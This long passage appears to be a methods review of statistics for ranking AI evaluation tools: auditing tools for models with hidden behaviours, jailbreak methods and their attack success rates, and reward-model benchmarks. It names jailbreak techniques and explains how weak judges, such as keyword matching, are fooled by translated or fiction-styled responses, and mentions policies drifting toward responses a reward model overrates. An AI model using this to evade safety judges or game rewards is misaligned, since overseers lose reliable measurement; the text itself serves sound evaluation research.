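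The counts can also change between versions of a study. Steering based on prefilled confessions beat the default on six behaviours in the March announcement and on eight in the current paper. Both counts are close to the seven expected by chance.

The sign test makes almost no assumptions about the scores, but it ignores the size of each difference, so a lead of 14 investigations to none counts the same as a lead of one investigation. It also has little power with 14 settings. If a tool had a 75% chance of winning on each new behaviour, it would reach 12 wins only 28% of the time.

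The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the sizes of the differences between two tools as well as their signs. It ranks the differences by absolute size, starting with 1 for the smallest, and adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses separately. Two small losses therefore count less against a tool than two large ones. The researcher has to assume that differences are comparable across settings, and that they would be symmetric around zero if the tools were equally good.

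### The Friedman test and the Nemenyi critical difference

Thirteen configurations form 78 pairs, and about four pairs would differ at the 5% level by chance if all the tools were equally good. A common solution in machine learning is to test the whole panel first and then the pairs, as Janez Demšar recommended in a 2006 article on comparing classifiers.

The researcher ranks the k tools within each of N settings, from 1 for the best to k for the worst, and averages each tool's ranks. If Rⱼ is the mean rank of tool j, the Friedman statistic is

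χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4].

If the k tools were equally good, every mean rank would be close to (k + 1)/2, which is 7 for 13 tools, and the statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A large value means at least one tool differs from the others but does not show which one.

The Nemenyi test then compares the pairs. Two tools differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

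CD = q√(k(k + 1)/(6N)).

The value of q depends on the number of tools and limits the chance of any false positive among all the pairs to 5%. For 13 tools it is 3.313. With 14 behaviours as the settings, the critical difference is 3.313 × √(182/84), or 4.9 places. Even if a tool came first in every setting, its lead would be significant only over tools with a mean rank of 5.9 or worse. Detecting a difference of two places would take 84 settings.

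Treating all 56 target models as separate settings would halve the critical difference to 2.4 places. But the four versions of each behaviour are related, so this would produce too many false positives.

The main objection to the Nemenyi test is that its result for two tools depends on which other tools are in the comparison. Suppose that tools A and B each beat the other in seven of 14 settings. A finishes one place above B in each of its wins, but B finishes 12 places above A in each of its own, because the other 11 tools all rank between them. B's mean rank is then better by (7 × 12 − 7 × 1)/14 = 5.5 places, which is a significant difference under the test. Without the other 11 tools, A and B would have equal mean ranks.

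Adding weak tools to a panel can also hide an advantage that holds in every setting. If B finishes one place above A in all 14 settings, their mean ranks differ by only 1, far below the critical difference of 4.9, but a sign test on the same two tools gives a p-value of 0.0001.

A researcher can keep other tools' scores from changing the difference between tools A and B by testing each pair separately, with a sign test or a Wilcoxon test, and adjusting the p-values for the number of pairs. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The choice of panel still affects the number of tests.

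With 78 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00064. Over 14 settings, a sign test meets that threshold only if one tool wins every time. A Wilcoxon test can also meet it if the tool loses only in the two settings with the smallest differences. If a researcher had planned only the 12 comparisons with the default agent, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0042, and 13 wins would be enough for the sign test.

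Ranks are useful when scores in different settings have different scales. AuditBench measures success rates on the same scale in every setting, so the average difference, with a confidence interval clustered by behaviour, is a better summary than ranks because it also shows how much a tool helps.

### Rankings of explanation methods

Feature-attribution researchers have compared tools across settings for longer than auditing researchers have. A feature-attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its influence on a model's output. The usual test removes the parts with the highest or lowest scores and measures how much the output changes.

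Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight attribution methods for image classifiers. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, combines 13 pairs of a network and a dataset with two orders of removal, for 26 settings. The rankings differed widely across datasets, networks and orders of removal, but were very consistent across copies of a network saved at different points in the same training run. A study that used such copies as its settings would have found a stable ranking that might not hold for another network.

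To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues compute the share P of settings in which one method beats another and convert it to log odds, log(P/(1 − P)). They then score each method so that differences between scores reflect these log odds. This avoids part of the problem with mean ranks because the comparison of two methods starts from their own wins and losses. However, if one method beats another in every setting, the log odds are infinite, so a small study would need to adjust for this.

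The choice of metric also matters. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) cites LATEC, a 2024 benchmark by Klein and colleagues, as earlier evidence that metrics disagree about explanation methods. *DocXEval* itself compares 13 methods using 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models that classify documents, label their contents or answer questions about them. It ranks the methods for each combination of dataset and model, applies the Friedman test, and then compares pairs of methods with Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction instead of the Nemenyi test.

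Many differences in rank were not significant. On two metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, all or nearly all of the methods were statistically indistinguishable. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1, and it was usually 0 because a little noise was enough to make a method fail. Most methods had almost the same infidelity score. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for this purpose.

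Some broader patterns were consistent. Simple gradient-based methods did poorly on most metrics. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and measures the change in the output, was among the best on faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model uses. Methods based on a model's attention weights were the most robust to small changes in the input. Saifullah and colleagues chose occlusion as the most reliable overall after also looking at sample explanations.

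There are two reasons for caution about that choice. First, like occlusion, most of the faithfulness metrics remove parts of the input and measure the change in the output, and the study used the same replacement values for the methods and the metrics, which could favour occlusion. Second, the combinations of dataset and model are not independent, because every model was tested on the same eight datasets. If each dataset counted as one observation, the smallest possible Wilcoxon p-value would be 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, and no pair of methods could be significant after Holm's correction for 78 comparisons. The significant differences therefore apply to these eight datasets and are weaker evidence about new ones.

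The three methods that did best across all the criteria gave conflicting explanations of the same model. On a dataset of scanned business documents, raw attention weights placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, placed most of them in the text.

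## Making attack success rates comparable before ranking red-teaming tools

In AuditBench, every tool got the same number of investigations and guesses, and the same judge scored the results. Published attack success rates seldom come from such uniform conditions. One paper may count a harmful request as a success if any of several hundred responses passes a keyword check, while another may allow only one response and require it to satisfy a strict rubric. A ranking built from such rates would partly reflect differences in test conditions, even if the researcher calculated its uncertainty intervals carefully.

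### Three conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the requests, the definition of success and the resources available to the attacker. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and if both rates measure them accurately. For red-teaming methods, this amounts to three conditions:

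1. Both rates describe the same quantity, with the same definition of success, the same kinds of request and the same target model.
2. Each method gets the same number of attempts per request, and the researcher combines the attempts into one result in the same way.
3. The judge makes errors at the same rates on the responses that each method produces.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare violating the second condition to running a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. Recruiting more patients would not fix the comparison. In their main example, a paper reported an 89% success rate for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older method, GCG, on the same Llama 2 model. The first rate used the best of 392 responses to each request and the second used a single response, so the 58-point gap does not show which method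 is more effective.

The first condition can fail because some of the requests are harmless. In a comparison of 17 methods by Chu and colleagues, 31% to 52% of the "harmful" requests succeeded without any attack, depending on the target model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

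### How the number of attempts changes the rate

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. This increase comes only from making more attempts, since the method's success rate per attempt stays the same.

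Real requests differ in difficulty, which slows the growth. If one request in a hundred always succeeded and the rest never did, the average success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 90. An average of 1% per attempt can therefore lead to any rate from 1% to 60% after 90 attempts, so researchers cannot use the formula to convert a published rate to a different number of attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a method called DeepInception on Vicuna, an open chat model, it succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each and on 66% with five, but the formula predicts 85% for five responses.

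In the same experiment, a ranking reversed when the response limits changed. DeepInception first got one response per request, while a method called rewriting got up to 25 across five separate searches. Rewriting led by 32 points, 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both methods at most five responses, DeepInception led by 50 points, 66% to 16%. Rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published rates, are 13 to 51 points for the first lead and 33 to 67 for the second, so the choice of 50 requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. But Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment and claim no statistical significance for any of their differences. They also reduced rewriting from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not be the only cause.

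*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods at equal budgets, counted in responses from the target model. It used 200 requests and recorded the success rate at every budget up to 100. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five responses, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Rough intervals are 7 to 27 points for TAP's lead and −0.2 to 9.2 points for Best-of-N's, so the data show that TAP loses its early advantage but don't quite show that Best-of-N overtakes it. Publishing the whole curve is still clearly better than publishing a single rate, because readers can look up the budget that matters to them.

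Attacks that use the same number of target responses can still require different amounts of computation. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 responses from the target on average, but it made many calls to a second model. He et al. count those calls separately because an attacker may have limited access to the target but plenty of computing power, or the reverse.

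Unmodified requests need as many attempts as the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues without any attack, 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, though with a different judge, and most of the others were below 60%. If the unmodified requests had been sent only once, the methods would have appeared responsible for success that repetition alone can produce.

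### Judge errors that differ between methods

Suppose that a method's true success rate is α. The judge accepts a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the real successes, and wrongly accepts a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the failures. On average, the reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In the invented example below, two methods are equally effective, but method B's failed responses mislead the judge more easily.

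| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Real successes that the judge accepts | 90% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge accepts | 5% | 25% |
| Reported success rate | 30.5% | 44.5% |

Method B appears to be 14 points better, but this estimate is wrong. With 400 requests per method, the 95% interval for its lead would be about 7 to 21 points, which most readers would take as strong evidence. Adding requests would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

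A judge can be equally accurate on two sets of responses and still distort the comparison between their attack success rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge is 80% accurate on both sets and both true rates are 50%, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes in the first set and mostly false alarms in the second.

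There is good evidence that judges' errors depend on the style of a response. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model restyle 100 responses while keeping their meaning, and human labels stayed the same for at least 99% of them. The widely used HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. Llama Guard 3 missed 4% of the originals and 2% of the story versions. A method whose responses tend to read like fiction would therefore get too low an attack success rate from the HarmBench classifier but not from Llama Guard 3.

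Judges' error rates also vary by subject. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated judges against 600 human-labelled responses. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. They missed 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If the true success rate were 40% in both subjects, these misses alone would lower the measured rate to 27% in biology and 35% in cybersecurity. The leaderboard also reports false positives by target model, which helps readers compare models. Ranking red-teaming methods requires the same figures for each method.

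False positives accumulate over repeated attempts, so an unequal budget can violate the third condition as well as the second. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, 39.5% of requests will appear to succeed within 50 attempts even if none do.

### The same method in first and last place

In their main comparison, published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight methods on three small open models, with 50 requests per model and three judges. The first judge, keyword matching, accepts any response that contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. It scores refusals zero and other responses by how specific and convincing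 they are. The table gives each method's average over the three models.

| Method | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
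| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource language method, which translates the request, ranks first under keyword matching and last under the StrongREJECT-style judge, where it does worse than no attack. Nguyen and colleagues read the method's 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack.

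Nguyen and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between the judges, but their table has enough data to calculate one. Between keyword matching and the StrongREJECT-style judge, ρ is −0.46 over the eight methods, with a Fisher interval of −0.89 to 0.41. Without the low-resource language method, ρ is −0.18, with an interval of −0.82 to 0.67. Eight methods are far too few to show how the two judges would rank red-teaming methods in general. However, the judges' disagreement about the low-resource language method doesn't depend on which other methods were included. That method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases under one judge and 4 of 150 under the other, a gap much too large to come from the choice of requests.

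A majority vote among the judges would not have solved the problem, because the classifier also put the translation method first. The classifier's ranking correlates at 0.77 with the keyword-matching ranking and at −0.55 with the StrongREJECT-style judge's ranking, again calculated from the table.

The third judge, a Qwen model, is also unproven, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check its accuracy against independent human labels. The same model helped to run two of the methods, PAP and PAIR, and PAP came first under its judgment. The three procedures also select responses differently when a method produces several. Keyword matching accepts a request if any response passes, whereas the classifier scores one response picked by a separate scorer. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how responses are selected.

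Earlier work with human labels supports the case against keyword matching. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected human scores for 1,361 responses produced with 17 methods, then compared each automated judge's ranking of the methods with the human ranking. The rank correlation (ρ) was −0.39 for keyword matching (Fisher interval −0.74 to 0.13), 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier (0.50 to 0.94) and 0.90 for StrongREJECT's own fine-tuned classifier (0.69 to 0.97). Keyword matching is therefore clearly worse than the other two, but 17 methods are too few to show which of those two is better.

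Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier paper's reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but the responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then found that methods which get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse. A judge that checks only for refusals can therefore favour the methods that most damage the target's abilities. More than two years later, the translation method in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues benefited from the same weakness in judging.

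### Human checks of the judges

Recent audits disagree about how good the better judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. Four open models received 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, both as plain requests and with four attack methods. People scored the responses from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The main analysis used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, and on average the judges did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

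The paper's title overstates what this means for judges in ordinary use. People rated only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier, had already accepted as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left a sample full of difficult cases. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the accepted responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% were false positives. The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its distribution of scores, which is heaviest at the harmless end, matches the counts.

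*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reported a much more favourable result in September, after testing six judges on 730 human-labelled responses from two datasets. The best judge, JADES, was 92% accurate on one dataset and 95% on the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The HarmBench classifier was 88% accurate on the first dataset. These results call for some caution because each dataset comes from a paper that also introduced one of the judges, although JADES did best on both.

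Differences in the share of real successes explain much of the conflict. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 5.8% of failures. If half of the responses are real successes, 94% of the responses it accepts will be real successes. If only 2% are, which is plausible for a method that makes thousands of attempts, that falls to 24%. A judge can therefore do well on a balanced dataset and still be wrong about most of the successes it reports for a particular method.

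In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that were genuine successes. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many opportunities for a false positive. False positives may also explain part of Best-of-N's steady rise in the curves from He and colleagues, who used an automated judge to score up to 100 responses per request.

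Multiplying by precision is only a rough correction. It leaves out successes the judge missed, which the researchers could not estimate because they labelled no rejected responses. It can also penalize a method too heavily when the judge accepts several responses to one request, because at least one is then more likely to be genuine. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several accepted responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

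### What standard harnesses solve

A harness is shared software that runs every method under the same conditions. HarmBench and JailbreakBench are the best-known examples for red-teaming. They fix the requests and the judge, which at least rules out easier requests or a more lenient judge as the reason for a new method's higher rate. Researchers also need to validate only one judge, rather than a new one for every paper. Mu argues that validating judges separately, as researchers do now, wastes effort and makes results harder to compare.

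But the same judge can still make different errors on different methods. HarmBench found that success rates fell as target models wrote longer responses, so it set a fixed limit on length. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that adding text to the end of a harmful answer should rarely make it harmless, and suggest that the judge's error rate may depend on length. If so, a fixed limit helps only when the methods produce responses of similar length.

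Harnesses also leave some choices open within a method. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) note in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that HarmBench does not specify which variant of an attack family to test, so a single rate may describe only one of many variants. He and colleagues observe that many evaluations keep each method's original search settings, so attempt budgets can also differ.

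A researcher can correct for judge errors by having people label a random sample of each method's results, including ones that the judge rejected. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For method B in the invented example, this is (0.445 − 0.25)/(0.90 − 0.25), which recovers the true rate of 30%. The correction needs many labels. If the false positive rate of 25% came from 50 labelled failures, its 95% interval would be about 13% to 37%, and the corrected success rate could be from 14% to 41%. With 500 labelled failures, the corrected rate would be between about 26% and 34%. Labelling that many for each of eight methods would be expensive, so it is usually better to start with a judge that produces few false positives and use the labels to check that its errors are similar across methods. When a rate counts the best of several attempts, people need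 to label the final result for each request, because error rates measured on single responses do not apply to it.

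## Testing whether a reward model benchmark predicts results in use

Like the judges in red-teaming studies, a reward model scores responses and sometimes makes errors. How much those errors matter depends on how a developer uses the scores. RewardBench 2's value to a developer therefore depends on whether more accurate reward models also give better results in use.

### Selection and training as criteria

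In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many rounds, the policy can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates and that the benchmark did not cover.

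Testing best-of-N takes little compute because every reward model can score the same stored responses, whereas reinforcement learning needs a separate training run for each reward model. In the study by Malik and colleagues, each run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours, while running the benchmark on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model took about eight minutes. They trained with 17 reward models. Training with all 113 that they tested in best-of-16 selection would have taken about 87,000 GPU hours, more than the 55,000 they used for the entire project.

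### Best-of-16 selection with 113 reward models

Across the 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result on seven tests, which included math, coding and factual questions. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91.

Many of the 113 reward models are closely related, though. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 reward models themselves and ran the benchmark on about 160 in total. If those 160 include all of their own, about 40 came from elsewhere, so at least 70 of the 113 were probably theirs. They built their reward models from nine base models, which were themselves derived from only three pretrained models (two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of Qwen 2.5). They trained them on two collections of preference data, separately or together. Many of the resulting models differ only in learning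 rate, number of passes through the data or random seed. Some of the outside models are related too. Seven of the top 21 in the published ranking come from one developer, Skywork, whose preference data was also one of the two collections.

Kish's formula gives a rough effective number of models, although it strictly applies to averages, not correlations. If the 113 models form 20 families of equal size and members of a family correlate at 0.5, the panel is equivalent to about 34 independent models, and the interval for the correlation widens to 0.75 to 0.93. If members of a family are interchangeable instead, the effective number is 20 and the interval is 0.70 to 0.95. The correlation is therefore strong under any plausible assumption about the families.

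The choice of generator limits the result more. All the responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators but rejected them because too many of the 16 responses were already correct, which left the reward models little to choose between. Using a weaker generator was a sensible way to get a measurable signal, but the benchmark may predict results less well for a developer who uses a stronger one.

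*ToolRM* (2025) tested more generators, using a benchmark for reward models that judge how language models call external software. It used 11 reward models to choose the best of 32 responses from each of six generators. The correlation between benchmark scores and the results of this selection averaged 0.84, and the averages for individual generators ranged from 0.62 to 0.94. With only 11 reward models, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.89, so it is unclear how much the generators really differ.

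### Training with 17 reward models

For the second criterion, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged the trained model's scores on nine tests. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1. The table groups the 17 reward models by how they were made.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
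|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the policy or a later version of it, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built from the policy, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1, 22.1 and 41.4 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
| Built from the policy, but trained only on Skywork's prompts | 2 | 65.8 and 67.1 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

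In the first group, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points but training results by only 1.2. The correlation within the group is −0.26, with an interval of −0.79 to 0.49, which is too wide to show whether the relation is negative or positive. A regression line is more informative because it keeps the size of the differences. It estimates that going from the group's lowest benchmark score to its highest would change the training result by between −1.4 and +0.7 points. Since training with any of these nine reward models improved the policy by about six points, the choice among them mattered little in this setup.

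Even the 1.2-point range could be noise. Two reward models in the first group have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a difference of 0.8 points. The policies from another such pair, built from Llama, scored 54.5 and 55.8, a difference of 1.3 points.

Each training result is the best checkpoint from several hyperparameter configurations. This selection raises the scores and may hide differences between reward models, because one that does poorly with the first configuration can do better with another. A developer who can run only one configuration might see larger differences.

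The overall correlation gives a very different impression. The table below shows Pearson correlations calculated from the published scores, with the same reward models in both columns.

| Reward models included | Number | Benchmark and best-of-16 | Benchmark and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the lowest scorer | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Without the three trained on flipped preferences | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
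| First group only | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The correlation of 0.72 has a p-value of about 0.001, but it depends almost entirely on one deliberately bad reward model, which scored 6.1 when guessing would have scored about 25. Spearman's rho over the same 17 reward models is −0.04. A wide range of quality also inflates the correlation with best-of-16, but a clear positive relation remains among the 14 ordinary reward models (0.65, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.88).

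For those 14, the benchmark score is useful for choosing a reward model for selection but misleading for training. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best result in best-of-16 selection. In training, however, it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the best reward model, which ranked 13th of 17 on the benchmark.

Another general benchmark would not have predicted training results any better. Malik and colleagues found the same weak relation with those results for RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of a benchmark called PPE. Scores on these benchmarks also correlate with one another at 0.89 to 0.98 across the 17 reward models.

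### Shared origin of the reward model and the policy

Across the 14 reward models, benchmark scores correlate negatively with training results, mostly because the three models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest scores and the worst results. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy.

Malik and colleagues' table allows a comparison of reward models built from different starting models, with the rest of the recipe held constant. With both preference collections, the reward model built from the policy led to a score of 60.4, and the two built from Llama led to 54.5 and 55.8. With the Tulu preferences alone, the two built from the policy led to 59.5 and 60.3, and the one built from Llama led to 56.4. The average gaps are 5.3 and 3.5 points, several times the differences between reward models with the same recipe. The gap persisted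 when they reran the mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy.

The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for a general rule is limited. The study has only one policy and one alternative origin, and Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both built from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. Every reward model also had to use the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. To tell a mismatch from some other weakness of the Llama-based reward models, a researcher would also have to train a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model. If shared origin is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do better there.

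The evidence on training prompts is even weaker. Only two reward models were trained only on Skywork's preferences. The one that most closely matches a model in the first group scored about 1.4 points below that model, which is close to the gap between two reward models with the same recipe.

A possible mechanism is that reward models favor text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues found a slight preference of this kind when they compared rankings of responses from eight language models, but did not test whether it affects training.

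### Similar accuracy, different results

Accuracy sometimes fails to predict training results even when the reward models and the policy come from the same model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used the same model as the policy. They varied the reward models' quality by flipping different shares of the preference labels. They then treated each reward model in turn as the "golden" standard and measured how much of the improvement from training on its rewards the other nine could reproduce.

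Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this measure in best-of-N selection and 0.61 in PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still gave quite different results. The design's 90 pairs come from only ten reward models. Flipping labels may also produce errors unlike those of reward models in ordinary use.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example with two reward models that write out a reason before choosing between responses. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Qwen3-8B improved when trained with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and deteriorated badly when trained with RRM-32B, although the rewards kept rising in both runs. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as Qwen3-8B, which may have helped. Even so, benchmark accuracy clearly failed to predict the bad result with RRM-32B.

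*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports similar exceptions among reward models of different sizes. Scores on the original RewardBench tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy write longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept answer length much more stable.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a reward model's accuracy can be a misleading guide to training results. Suppose a prompt has an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1, and the policy writes the mediocre answer far more often than the excellent one. With accurate rewards, training first makes the mediocre answer more likely because the policy is rewarded for it so often, and the policy can then stay stuck there for a long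 time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves directly towards the excellent one. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes have hardly any effect. The same error can therefore harm one policy and be harmless or even useful for another.

They proved these results for a simplified policy, then trained four real policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. Most studies of this kind don't repeat their training runs. They also devised a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores all the inferior responses below the policy's current average. This version usually predicted the training results better, but none of the correlations reached 0.4 and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation of 0.4 has an interval of −0.22 to 0.79, so a fairly strong relation remains possible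 for any one policy. The main measure of success was itself a score from another reward model, although the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

### Validation panels of four to seven reward models

Papers that introduce a benchmark often argue that it predicts training results better than earlier ones. The panels behind these claims can be very small.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares the benchmark scores of four reward models with the math, coding and safety results of policies trained with them. It reports a Pearson correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The p-values, 0.07 and 0.51, correspond to 12 data points, so each reward model counts three times. Even if the 12 points were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be −0.03 to 0.85 and −0.41 to 0.70. The abstract nevertheless calls the correlation strong.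 Four reward models are too few to establish that RM-Bench predicts training results, or that it does so better than RewardBench.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for reward models meant to reflect an individual user's preferences, and claim that it correlates significantly better with results in use than earlier benchmarks do. They tested this on six reward models, three from Skywork and three from the InternLM2 series. Spearman's rho was 0.26 for best-of-16 selection and 0.37 for PPO, compared with values between 0.03 and 0.14 for the two older benchmarks. The exact two-sided p-values for the new benchmark are 0.66 and 0.50, and the confidence interval for the higher correlation runs from −0.65 to 0.92. These results are consistent with a benchmark that has no relation to results in use, and they cannot show that it is better than the other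 two.

The paper also reports an NDCG of about 0.92. This measure gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking, so the score is high mainly because the benchmark put the right reward model first, which a random order would do one time in six. The benchmark put the smallest InternLM2 model last, but that model came second in both uses.

Ma and colleagues base their correlation on six reward models. They defend the ranking by pointing out that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly 800 to 1,100 pairs of responses in each of three subject areas, with a margin of about three percentage points, but this confuses the number of test items with the number of tools. The order of the six is also uncertain, since four have average accuracies between 65.9% and 68.5%.

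The correlations reported by Lai and colleagues look much stronger. Their fidelity score counts a judgment as correct only if the reward model's stated reason also matches a reference. On one benchmark, its Pearson correlation with training results was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for ordinary accuracy. Judging by the published scores, these correlations appear to cover seven reward models: RRM-32B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and four that the researchers trained from the two Qwen models. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, so most of the advantage comes from one reward model. Fidelity did reveal a problem with RRM-32B that accuracy did not, which is a good reason to test the fidelity score on a larger and more varied set of reward models.

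A somewhat larger panel can support a positive result if the relation is strong. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same Tulu policy with 17 reward models. Its own cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variance in training results, which means a correlation of at least 0.77, with a confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.91. If the 17 reward models are related, they provide less evidence than this interval implies. An older multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variance, so a benchmark may predict training results well when it tests the same kind of skill as the criterion.

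### Accuracy as a necessary condition

Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training results but does not guarantee them. Their data support the second claim well, since one clear counterexample would be enough and each of the three Llama-based reward models is one.

The evidence that accuracy is necessary is weaker. The three reward models with low scores gave poor results, but two of them scored below guessing. The third scored 41.4 and improved the policy by 2.3 points, whereas one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. This suggests a threshold in the forties, but only one reward model scored between guessing and 49.8. All three low scorers were also trained on flipped preferences, so their poor results may have a cause other than low accuracy. A reward model probably has to be much better than guessing, but there is no sign that further accuracy helped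 above a score of 50.

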